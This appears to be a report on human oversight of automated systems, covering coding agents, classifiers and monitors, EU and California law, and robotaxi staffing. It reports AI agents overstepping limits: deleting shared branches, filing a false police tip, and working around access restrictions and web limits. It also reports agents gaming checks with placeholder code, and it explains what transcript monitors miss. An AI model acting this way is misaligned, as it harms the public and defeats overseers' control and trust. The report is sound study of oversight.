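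Noticing such an error requires evidence from outside the ratings. Programmers can run the code, and OpenAI's researchers could judge an answer about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin because they already knew what would happen. Users sometimes notice a wrong answer, but a patient who asks about a drug because they don't know the right dose would have difficulty recognizing a wrong one. Annotators may recognize a bad instruction, though some in AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey were frustrated that they could not give more detailed feedback. For legal or medical answers, a developer could pay other experts to answer some of the same questions without seeing the rubric or the model's answers. It would also need to ensure that they did not ask a chatbot.

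## Supervising AI agents that write code and act online

After annotators help train a language model, somebody also has to supervise it when it works as an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Programming accounted for nearly half of the agent actions in the study. Anthropic sells a coding agent, Claude Code, which writes and runs code on a programmer's computer. A later Anthropic study found that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

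### Where a person can intervene

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident from the company's internal log of agent misbehavior. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are parallel versions of a program's code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A person can intervene at five points in a case like this.

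| Point | What the user could do | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the task | Write "only on my computer" | The agent leaves the shared branches alone |
| Approving an action | Refuse the delete command | The branches survive |
| Interrupting | Stop the agent while it lists the shared branches | The branches survive if the user is quick enough |
| Reviewing the result | Notice that branches are missing | Colleagues may still have copies |
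| Reading logs afterward | Find the command that deleted them | The user can prevent a repetition |

Users can prevent more harm by intervening early, but they know less at that stage. They can't foresee every misunderstanding when writing a task, and the log shows what went wrong only after the agent has acted. Late review is good enough if the user can undo the action. A programmer can discard a bad edit but can't take back an email to a customer. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions by agents its customers had built, only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. That is still about 8,000 actions, and the figure is an estimate because Claude classified them.

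### Permission prompts

By default, Claude Code asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic reports that users accept 93 percent of these requests and warns of "approval fatigue," a form of automation complacency in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The approval rate alone doesn't show how careful users are. Suppose 70 of 1,000 requests are harmful. A careful user refuses exactly those 70, while a careless user who refuses 70 requests at random stops about five harmful ones and approves the other 65. Both users have an approval rate of 93 percent. Users also refuse some safe requests because they prefer another solution. And if only one request in 1,000 is harmful, even a user who approves everything will rarely make a mistake, though that one mistake could do serious damage.

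A company could find out how carefully people check an agent's requests by measuring how long they look at each one and how often they later undo something they approved. It could also insert a few test requests that a careful user should refuse. Finding enough time to check carefully is likely to be a problem. If an agent asks for permission 300 times a day, the user needs 25 minutes to spend five seconds on each request and five hours to spend a minute on each.

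### How experienced users supervise

Anthropic found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent work without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

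Anthropic concludes that experienced users have changed how they oversee agents. New users approve each action in advance and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic calls the experienced users' approach "some form of active monitoring" and argues that people don't have to approve every action if they can intervene when it matters.

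This is a sensible way to use limited attention, but the interruption rate is weak evidence that people are watching closely. Users who have turned off the prompts can stop an action only by interrupting, so the rate would probably rise even if they paid no more attention than before. The Decoder read the same figures more skeptically, concluding that experienced users grant more freedom without intervening much more often.

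In Anthropic's sample, 32 percent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17 percent happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 14 percent because the user had received enough help or wanted to take the next step alone. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, they correct the agent in about 3 percent of turns. The study did not measure how many turns needed correction, so it is unclear whether that rate is enough.

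Heavy users may also have differed from the start. The comparison covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published it the following February, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged at least five a day. They may have been skilled programmers who already trusted agents, in which case experience with Claude Code explains less of the difference.

Most turns are short enough to watch, with a median of about 45 seconds. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, before declining somewhat. Turns that long exceed the half hour that Bainbridge says even a motivated person can spend watching a display where little happens.

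Claude can also stop on its own to ask a question. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches. These questions have the same weakness as a robotaxi's requests for help, because an agent that doesn't notice it has misunderstood its task has no reason to ask, and the agent that deleted the shared branches did not ask.

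In agents built by Anthropic's customers, people appeared to be involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on complex ones, which are probably harder to check. But fewer interventions do not necessarily mean worse results. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's own staff went from an average of 5.4 interventions per session to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

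### Software that approves actions

Users who tire of permission prompts can turn them off completely, which Anthropic considers unsafe in most situations. Its alternative, auto mode, leaves most approvals to software. The agent may read files and edit its current project without a check, because the user can review and reverse those edits later. For riskier actions, such as running commands or contacting websites, a classifier based on another Claude model approves or blocks them.

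The classifier works in two stages. A quick first stage flags anything suspicious, and a slower second stage reasons about the flagged cases. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence what the classifier approves.

In Anthropic's tests, auto mode blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. For example, one user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed change, which does not give it permission to overwrite the project's history.

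When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. The user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. Suppose agents take 10,000 actions that reach the classifier, and ten are dangerous. At the measured rates, the classifier would block eight of the dangerous actions and about 40 harmless ones, and let the other two dangerous actions run. No person would have to decide on any of the 10,000 actions unless the blocks reached one of those limits.

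A careful person would probably do better than this on a handful of requests. Anthropic writes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who examine every action, and that it should not replace careful human review where the stakes are high. It is an improvement for users who had turned off the prompts or approved them without reading. The 93 percent approval rate doesn't show how many users belong to each group.

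### The Bun port

Approving an agent's actions is different from checking its work, and agents can write code much faster than people can read it. In May 2026, agents translated Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs with more than 22 million monthly downloads, from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer supervised the translation over 11 days. That engineer, Jarred Sumner, created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He has an interest in the result, but his account is unusually detailed about what went wrong.

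The old program had 535,496 lines without comments, so the agents translated nearly 49,000 lines a day. At an assumed rate of 400 lines an hour, a careful reader would need about 120 hours a day to read that much code. The new version was longer. The final change added 1,009,272 lines, or about 92,000 a day, which would take 230 hours a day to read at the same rate and 46 hours a day to skim at 2,000 lines an hour.

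Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to do the translation by hand. The AI cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. But Sumner writes that the team would never have done the translation by hand, so the agents did not take over existing work. As with surveillance drones, a cheaper method led to a larger job, which somebody then had to check.

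### What replaced reading every line

Before the agents wrote any code, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate each common pattern. Claude turned the discussion into a written guide, and Sumner tested the process on three of the 1,448 files. Then up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the translation itself took about two days. Most of the remaining time went into getting the translated code to work.

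For each file, one agent wrote the Rust code, two others compared it with the Zig original, and a fourth applied their corrections. Later, the reviewing agents saw only the changed code and were told to assume it was wrong. They caught several plausible-looking mistakes that the compiler had accepted, including code that would have released the same memory twice.

Bun's tests also made the translation easier to check. The team had written them in a third language, so the same tests could run on the old and the new version. On one operating system, the tests made nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the new code only after confirming that every test passed on all six platforms and that the agents had not skipped or deleted any.

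Sumner mostly corrected the process rather than individual lines of code. Within about two minutes of starting on the full set of files, the agents began running commands that interfered with each other's unfinished work, so Sumner had those commands banned. Later, when the agents had to get the code to compile, they replaced difficult functions with empty placeholders and wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours. A single correction like this changed the behavior of dozens of agents at once, but Sumner had to notice the pattern first.

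Sumner also read a lot of the new code next to the original and checked that the AI reviewers were catching discrepancies. Even twelve hours of careful reading on each of the 11 days would have covered only about 5 percent of the new lines.

### What the checks missed

The port introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. One came from a line that looks almost the same in both languages. The line performs an action inside a check that the action had the right result. Rust leaves such checks out of the version that users receive, so the action was left out too. The feature worked in the version that developers use for testing but failed in some cases for users.

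Another fault came from a temporary number that an agent had left in the code. It lowered the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects had more. The lower limit also exposed an old mistake that the agents had copied from the Zig version. Comparing the two versions could not have revealed this mistake, because both contained it.

Nineteen faults in a million lines is one in about 53,000, and the new version fixes 128 bugs from the old one. But people had noticed only these 19 by July, when the new version had not yet been officially released. Claude Code had been running on it since June 17, and Sumner says barely anyone noticed the change. This is good evidence that common uses work, but weaker evidence that rare ones do.

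The reviewing agents may also share blind spots with the agent that wrote the code, since all were Claude. Separate instructions prevent a reviewer from favoring the writer's reasoning, but they don't give it different knowledge. If Claude misunderstands a feature of Rust, the writer and both reviewers can make the same mistake, just as human raters and an AI judge can both prefer the same wrong answer.

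A translation is also much easier to check than a new program. The old version defines the right behavior, and Bun's developers had already written the tests. For a new feature, someone has to decide what it should do before anyone can test it. If agents write both the code and the tests, they can build the same misunderstanding into both, and the tests will pass even though the code is wrong.

After the merge, the team set up software that continuously feeds unusual inputs to the parts of Bun that interpret code and data files. When the software finds a bug, Claude proposes a fix and a person reviews it. By July, 100 billion runs had led to around 15 proposed fixes. People can easily review 15 fixes carefully, but the method finds only failures that a computer can recognize, such as crashes.

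### When review becomes the bottleneck

Few teams will translate a million lines in 11 days, but much smaller increases in output can exceed their capacity for review. Suppose each of ten programmers spends two hours a day reading colleagues' code at 400 lines an hour. Together they can review 8,000 lines a day, which is more than enough if they write 3,000. If they start using agents and produce 30,000 lines a day, the backlog grows by 22,000 lines a day and reaches 110,000 after a five-day week. Clearing it would take nearly 14 working days, even with no new code to review.

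To keep up, the ten programmers could each review 400 lines an hour for seven and a half hours a day, which would leave almost no time to direct the agents. Or they could keep to two hours a day and read 1,500 lines an hour. A record of approved changes would look the same either way.

Code waiting for review creates pressure to approve it, because colleagues need it and newer changes may depend on it. The delay doesn't block an ambulance, though, as a stalled robotaxi can. Checking a random sample works well for measuring the average quality of insurance decisions but is less useful for code, because one wrong line among thousands can let an intruder into a system even when the average quality is high.

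Teams can still decide which code most needs a human reader. They could read every line that handles passwords or payments and rely on tests for a page that displays the weather. They could also limit how much code agents submit, as Zoox can limit the number of robotaxis in service when its remote assistants are too busy, but they would lose some of the speed they bought the agents for.

### The false police tip

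Some agents act on real websites without anyone approving their actions or reviewing the results the same day. On July 18, 2026, during an automated test, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 filled out a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the public can give Philadelphia police information about unsolved killings. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model was assigned to invent example tasks and perform them on randomly selected webpages.

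The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, but the website contained no description of a perpetrator. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but "the instructions did not rule out form submissions."

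Anthropic discovered the fake tip on September 28, after 72 days, and told the police on October 7. Until then, the police had not known about it. They called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable," according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The website had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached the center that vets tips. If the spam filter had let it through, investigators could have spent more than two months treating it as a possible lead.

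A person who saw the message before the model sent it would have needed only a few seconds to refuse. This decision was much easier than most of those about targets or hate speech earlier in this report, but no one was required to make it. If the test had required approval on every webpage, a tired reviewer might have approved this message too without checking it. Requiring approval only before the model submitted a form would have produced far fewer requests.

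The tip was one of several incidents in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its own web access. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

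Fortune reports that Anthropic classified most of these actions as "persistence," meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it could not complete a task. A person would often expect an agent to stop and ask when it reaches a restriction, so an agent that works around one removes an opportunity for supervision.

Anthropic shut down the testing process behind the false tip and added a validation step for future tests. It also turned off live internet access in all internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. Without access, a model can't send false tips even if no one is watching, but developers learn less about how their agents behave on real websites.

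### How monitors select cases for people

No company could have people read everything its agents do, so software scans the logs first and flags some cases for review. Some monitors work while the agent is running. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a testing environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

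Such a monitor detects only what its designers specified. The Philadelphia test deliberately sent the model to real webpages, so internet access was expected, and filling out a form is not an attempt to escape. A monitor with those two criteria would probably not have alerted anyone to the false tip.

Other monitors search old records. In 2026 Anthropic looked for cases in which Claude had broken into outside systems during security tests, after a setup error had connected supposedly isolated tests to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first search of about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did in each test, found three incidents. In August, while preparing material for METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, staff discovered that the search had left out some transcripts from tests that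 also had internet access. They found a fourth incident in those transcripts, dating from January. Even an accurate monitor would have missed this incident, because nobody had given it those transcripts.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected the 9.2 million, or about 2 percent, that contained signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

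At one minute per transcript, reading all 481 million would take about 5,000 employees a year. Reading the 9.2 million would still take about 95 employees, which explains why Anthropic left the second review to Claude as well. People could then focus on a small number of cases, but they depended on two automatic selections to find them.

The search found all four known incidents, which is encouraging but not a strong test. A search that catches only half of all such incidents would still find all four by chance one time in 16. Anthropic also knew about these four when it began, and unknown incidents may look different. Its staff found the false tip 19 days after Anthropic published these results. The tip doesn't contradict the results, since Anthropic considers it much less severe than a break-in, but a search for break-ins can easily miss a lie in a web form.

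That leaves about 472 million transcripts that the first scan did not select. As with insurance claims, a random sample would reveal common problems but not rare ones. If people read 10,000 of these transcripts and found no incidents, there could still be about 140,000 incidents among the 472 million. Planted examples would test the monitor better, but only if they resembled failures nobody has thought of yet, which is hard to do.

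A second monitor with different criteria would also help, particularly if it came from another developer and did not share Claude's blind spots. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. People outside the company can also find some failures, but only if they know to look. The police found the false tip in the website's own records, where it had been since July, after Anthropic told them about it.

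## Laws that require a human overseer

Companies mostly decide how many people watch their systems and how long each person has per case. Some laws now require a human overseer, but they usually describe the abilities and powers that person must have. Few set a number of overseers or a time limit per case that an inspector could measure.

### The EU AI Act

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, reproduced by the European Commission, requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider is usually the company that develops the system. High-risk systems include software that ranks job applicants or assesses loan applications, but the rule does not apply to purely military systems. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. They must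 also be able to override any output and stop the system safely.

These abilities cover much of what real control requires, but only one provision sets a minimum number of people. When a system identifies somebody remotely, for example by facial recognition, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities from this requirement if they consider it disproportionate.

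The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organizations that use a system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. But the article leaves them free to organize their own resources, and it sets no minimum for staff or time per case and no maximum workload.

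Suppose an employer gives one well-trained recruiter full authority to overrule software that screens 4,000 job applications a day. In an eight-hour day, the recruiter has 7.2 seconds for each. A regulator could argue that this is not "effective" oversight, or that "necessary support" includes enough time. The employer could answer that it has broken no limit in the law.

The outcome would depend on how regulators test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. The recruiter would pass a checklist covering training and authority. In an experiment, the regulator could add applications that the software had wrongly rejected and count how many the recruiter caught. If the recruiter caught all of 60, the regulator could be about 95 percent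 confident that the true miss rate was below 5 percent, but only for similar errors reviewed at the same pace.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, as Euronews (2025) reported. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set the new dates, citing late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities.

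| Systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, exam grading and credit | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in products that EU safety law already regulates | August 2, 2028 |
| Systems already in use before these dates | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems intended for public authorities, including older ones | August 2, 2030, at the latest |

The same regulation weakened a general duty to train staff. Organizations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now only have to take measures to support that understanding. The stricter training requirement for overseers of high-risk systems remains.

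### Meaningful involvement under data protection law

An older European law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already applies. Article 22 gives people a right, with several exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can therefore avoid the restriction by involving a person in the decision.

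European regulators have tried to prevent companies from providing human oversight in name only. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) quotes their guidance that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture." Under the guidance, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant information. The UK's data protection regulator wrote that a decision remains automated if a person rubber-stamps it.

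The Dutch regulator published more detailed guidance in July 2025. Reviewers must weigh all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). The guidance also includes questions about staff, technology, work processes and governance, according to NL Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025). These questions could lead an organization to notice that its reviewers have too little time, but they do not set a numerical limit.

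Under some guidance, an algorithm's decisions may also count as solely automated if reviewers agree with it too often. High agreement is a reason to investigate, but it can also mean the algorithm is accurate. If 20 of 1,000 decisions are wrong, a perfect reviewer agrees with the other 980, or 98 percent. A rule that allowed at most 90 percent agreement would force this reviewer to reverse 80 correct decisions as well.

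### Thirty seconds to answer

*California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)* (2024), which took effect on July 1, 2026, sets time limits for companies with driverless cars. A company must have a telephone line for emergency responders, and a remote human operator must answer within 30 seconds. Responders next to a car must be able to reach an operator equally fast through a device in the vehicle. If officials send a message closing an area because of an emergency, the company has two minutes to tell its fleet to leave or avoid it.

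During the San Francisco blackout, one dispatcher's call to Waymo lasted 53 minutes. But the new standard should not be expensive to meet. The city's 31 calls that afternoon and evening took 156 minutes over about five hours, enough to keep one telephone line busy about half the time. Even if the callers had spent all of that time talking instead of mostly waiting, the Erlang C formula suggests that three people doing nothing else could have answered 98 percent of the calls immediately. Waymo would have needed more people if the calls had come in bursts or from several cities at once.

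The operator must be able to immobilize the car, let an official move it, or move it as the official directs, but the law sets no deadline for any of these. An operator who answered in ten seconds and then spent 40 minutes trying to move the car would have met the 30-second limit. That limit applies to answering emergency responders, not to answering a car that is waiting for a remote assistant. The law also requires the operator to have "situational awareness" of every driverless car the company has on public roads. With thousands of cars, that can hardly mean more than having a map and a list of alerts.

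The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the state's final autonomous vehicle rules on April 28. The rules include training and permit requirements for remote drivers and assistants. They also let the department restrict a company's fleet size, service area or speed when public safety requires it. The department could therefore stop a company from adding cars faster than it can support them, even without a rule fixing the number of assistants per car.

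### Vehicles per supervisor

Some rules and proposals set a minimum ratio of remote workers to vehicles. Trial guidelines that China's Ministry of Transport issued in December 2023 let driverless taxis use remote safety officers in approved areas, with at least one officer for every three vehicles. In California, Senate Bill 1246 would have required at least one remote assistant or driver for every five passenger vehicles, according to the California Legislature. The bill would also have required these workers to be in the United States and hold a California driver's license.

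The table applies these ratios to Waymo's whole fleet in February 2026, although neither would actually cover all of it.

| | Vehicles per person on duty | On duty for 3,000 vehicles | Employees, at 4.8 per seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's own staffing | 43 | 70 | 336 |
| California proposal | 5 | 600 | 2,880 |
| Chinese guidelines | 3 | 1,000 | 4,800 |

The California ratio would help in a surge. If each answer took a minute, 600 assistants could respond to one question from each of the 829 Waymos in the blackout area in less than two minutes, while 70 would need about 12. But on an ordinary day, most of the 600 would have nothing to do, because Waymo's requests keep at most 70 people busy on average. The others could watch cars that had not asked for help, but people are bad at that kind of monitoring.

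A fixed ratio of assistants to cars also stays the same when the technology improves or a storm makes every car need help. A limit on how long a car may wait in traffic would be more flexible, because a company could meet it with more staff, better software or fewer cars on the road. But an inspector can check the ratio on any day by counting assistants, while a waiting-time limit may not be tested until an emergency.

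Other countries have described the supervisor's role without setting a ratio. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a "technical supervisor," a person who can deactivate a vehicle remotely and approve maneuvers it proposes. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for licensed operators of vehicles that have no responsible driver on board, and leaves the details to later regulations. In the United States, Senator Markey's office (2026) promised a federal bill with standards for remote assistants' location and qualifications, transmission delays, and reporting, but the announcement did not mention a ratio.

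### Little data on compliance

AB 1777 relies on companies to certify their own compliance. The DMV cannot renew or reinstate a permit, or let a company expand the conditions in which its cars operate, without this certification. The law does not require companies to publish how quickly they answer calls.

In comments on the draft vehicle rules, SFMTA, San Francisco's transportation agency, asked for monthly reports on how many emergency calls companies answered within 30 seconds, one minute or two minutes, and how many took longer. It pointed out that neither the draft nor the accompanying explanation mentioned such data. The DMV's summary of the final rules lists new reports on system failures, stuck vehicles, hard braking and miles traveled, but none on how quickly companies answer calls.

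Outsiders therefore learn about compliance mainly when something goes wrong. On the Fourth of July, three days after AB 1777 took effect, Waymos blocked traffic. Mayor Lurie later wrote that the manual overrides for public safety staff reportedly "did not work as designed" (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). The new law requires that police and firefighters have access to these overrides in cars that have them.

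### Green's argument

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, doubts that requiring an overseer protects people. Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by automated systems, 14 emphasized human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement. According to Green, few cited evidence that people can oversee algorithms.

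The research Green reviews mostly suggests that human overseers can't provide the oversight these laws require. People are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong, so they reject good advice and follow bad advice. London police officers judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrule software that recommends releasing a defendant before trial, and several studies found that they treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explaining how an algorithm reached its result can make people trust it more even when it is wrong.

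A requirement that does not work can still do harm by making a flawed system seem safe. Green's main example is a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, provided they used their own discretion. The court upheld the sentence in the case partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the program. Green considers this reasoning circular. If the program may not change any sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it may, the court still has to decide whether it is accurate and fair enough.

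Green would keep people involved but proposes institutional oversight as an alternative, which would require an agency to justify an algorithm before using it. The agency should reject some uses outright, such as those that violate fundamental rights. For the rest, how people and the algorithm should divide the work depends on how trustworthy the algorithm is and how much individual judgment the decision requires.

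| | Little individual judgment needed | Much individual judgment needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm makes most or all decisions | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |
| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |

If people will work with the algorithm, the agency must test whether they can oversee it, first in experiments with ordinary volunteers and then with the professionals who will do the work. The public or an elected body then reviews the results and decides whether to approve the system. Green models this review on cities such as Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments need the city council's approval for surveillance technology. After approval, the agency monitors how people use the algorithm, for example by checking overrides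 for racial bias.

### Evidence that review can work

Some reviewers do catch errors. Green cites a 2020 study in which De-Arteaga and colleagues looked at child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. A program gives them a score that estimates the risk to each child. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong, and the workers were less likely to follow these than the correct ones. It probably helped that they had information the program did not use, such as what the caller had told them.

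People also make better use of an algorithm's advice if they have to reach a preliminary decision before they see it. This takes longer because the reviewer has to judge every case from the beginning, so it would be one of the first safeguards to disappear if caseloads rose.

Much of Green's evidence also concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. A reviewer cannot look up the answer, and may well be worse at guessing it than the algorithm. Many of the checks that robotaxis and coding agents require are easier for a person. A person can see whether a school bus has its lights flashing, and could have recognized in seconds that an AI model should not have been sending a witness statement to the police. Green's conclusion is strongest where the overseer has neither better information nor better judgment than the software.

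The alternative has a related weakness: an elected council may not understand an algorithm any better than a caseworker does, though it can take months and consult experts. Also, an experiment in which professionals review 40 cases a day does not show that they can review 400. The approval could therefore specify the caseload the agency tested and require a new test before anyone raises it.

### The moral crumple zone

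Requiring a human overseer also gives people someone to blame when the system fails. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

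Green describes a similar case. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and the city's police chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed." The department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it. The detective could have investigated more carefully, but had no say in the decision to use the system.

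The prosecution of Rafaela Vasquez after the Tempe crash only partly fits the idea. She could have braked in time if she had been watching the road, but Uber had made inattention more likely and rarely checked for it, so she can deserve some blame while Uber deserves more.

The AI Act places its duties on providers and deployers, not on the individual reviewer. California police likewise send a notice of a driverless car's traffic violation to the company, not to a remote assistant. Neither rule stops an employer from dismissing the person who clicked "approve." A record of workload would help that person. If the logs show that the recruiter had 4,000 applications a day, the employer would struggle to blame a missed error on personal carelessness.

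### Should companies have to publish their figures?

All seven autonomous vehicle companies that Markey questioned refused to disclose how often people intervene. Fraud law does not make them disclose it. The SEC acted against Presto for misleading investors about its automation, but a company that publishes no intervention rate has made no false statement about that rate.

Mandatory disclosure would let regulators and the public compare companies if the law defined the terms. The law would have to specify whether parked cars count as part of the fleet, and whether a car's request for help counts if the software resolves the problem before a person answers. Platforms in the EU, for example, must publish the size of their content moderation staff, but the figures are hard to compare because platforms count multilingual moderators in different ways.

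Cities also need the data for planning. SFMTA wants to search Waymo's records of stopped cars for patterns, such as depots too close to emergency facilities. It also wants companies to write emergency plans, test them with the city and update them as their fleets grow. A national average of interventions per mile would help little with such planning.

The companies object mainly that such figures are trade secrets. This is plausible for detailed current data, but a regulator could publish totals after a delay and give the details only to emergency planners. The objection is weaker when a car blocks a public street, since anyone nearby can see it. San Francisco has asked the state to decide in advance which data are public, because ride-hailing companies have been litigating similar claims for more than a decade.

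A more serious objection is that a published rate could encourage companies to design cars that request help too rarely. California has used a flawed measure before, requiring reports of every disengagement during testing, including precautionary ones. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the agency dropped this requirement because the reports did not provide meaningful safety insights. Test drivers now trigger a report only when they take over because of a system failure that affects the driving.

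Suppose a company's cars ask for help 10,000 times a week, and a human assistant corrects the car's plan in 1,000 of those cases. The company then programs the cars to ask only when they are less certain, which eliminates 5,900 unnecessary requests and 100 necessary ones. The published rate of requests falls by 60 percent, but 100 times a week a car now carries out a mistake that an assistant would have corrected. Publishing the share of requests that lead to a correction would not expose the problem, because that share would rise from 10 percent to 22.5 percent, as if the cars had become better at judging when to ask.

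Assistants cost money, so companies already have a reason to reduce requests for help. Keeping the number of requests secret therefore does not remove the danger that cars will ask too rarely. A regulator could counter this danger by also requiring figures on collisions, traffic violations and stuck vehicles, and by having people review a random sample of situations in which the car did not ask for help.
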